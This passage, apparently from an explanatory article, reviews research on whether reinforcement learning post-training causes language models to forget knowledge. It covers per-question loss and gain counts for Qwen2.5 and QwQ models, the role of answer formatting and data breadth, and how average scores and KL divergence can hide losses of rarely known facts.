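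Reinforcement learning can also damage older knowledge. In a simplified simulation, Chen and colleagues represented what a model knows as one hump on a curve and its attempt at a new task as another. Reinforcement learning moved the second hump towards the target and damaged the first only when the target was far away. When the curve had a single hump, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. It is unclear whether a question with no right answers in 128 samples counts as "far away" in a real model, but this is worth testing because Yang and colleagues recommend favouring such questions.

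### Forgetting in published models

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of already released models, from before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly after, and the reverse, instead of comparing averages. They then subtracted the changes expected from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

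The table shows some of their results for two models built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. One had ordinary instruction tuning, and the other, QwQ, had large-scale reasoning training with reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of all questions in each category.

| Category | Instruction-tuned: lost | Instruction-tuned: gained | QwQ: lost | QwQ: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
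| Knowledge | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Culture | 15.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Written mathematics | 3.9 | 18.6 | 1.1 | 54.8 |

QwQ lost the right answer to 13% of the questions, although its average knowledge score fell by only about 4 points. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause most of this loss, since instruction tuning led to a similar one.

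The category names are also misleading. "Knowledge" includes tests of counting objects and understanding short stories, as well as questions about general facts. "Culture" consists of two tests, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films. Losses in these categories don't show that a model has forgotten obscure facts.

Some of the losses come from how a model presents its answers rather than from lost knowledge. A version of Qwen2.5-Math trained with GRPO lost 21% of answers across all categories, but it often ignored the required format and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a program. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish such failures from missing knowledge. When they used a language model to extract the answers, the apparent damage in the worst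 cases shrank.

Across the released reasoning models, Harmon and colleagues found no clear difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This may not contradict the two controlled studies, because the models differed in their starting points, training data and length of training, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the method. The variety and amount of data seemed to matter more. Models trained on a wide mixture forgot less than models trained only on mathematics or code. INTELLECT-2, a large model trained with reinforcement learning, lost only 1.3% of its answers but gained only 1.4%, so it may have forgotten little because training hardly changed it.

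The controlled studies are better evidence of the method's effect when everything else is equal, but Harmon and colleagues' results are a better guide to what developers should expect in practice. Developers may protect more knowledge by choosing broad training data than by switching methods.

### Losing rare facts unnoticed

None of these three studies reports forgetting separately for rare and common facts, and an average can hide a difference between them. Suppose 5% of a test's questions are about obscure subjects, and a model's accuracy on them falls from 40% to 20%. This lowers the overall score by one point, which a gain of just over one point on the other questions would offset.

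Counting individual answers helps, but it still misses losses of weak knowledge. If training cuts how often a model names the composer's home town from 10% of its answers to 1%, the model will usually be marked wrong both before and after, so the test will record no change. But later training will have almost no correct answers left to strengthen.

Staying close to the original model protects weak knowledge less than strong knowledge. Suppose training cuts the probability of a right answer to a tenth of its former value and the other answers share the lost probability. The KL divergence on that question is about 1.85 if the answer started at 90%, but only about 0.14 if it started at 10%. By this measure, losing most of a well-known fact is about 13 times as large a change as losing most of a weakly held one. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL divergence on the new task, so a small value doesn't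 guarantee that answers about an unrelated composer stayed the same.

To test this directly, researchers could sample many answers to factual questions before and after reinforcement learning, and sort the questions by the number of relevant training documents, which they could count for OLMo. The closest existing evidence, from Yang and colleagues, is mildly reassuring. With 256 samples per question, their models answered similar numbers of questions correctly before and after reinforcement learning, so it probably hadn't erased many low-probability answers. But those questions were of the same kinds as the ones in training, and a developer would also need to know how reinforcement learning affected subjects it didn't cover.
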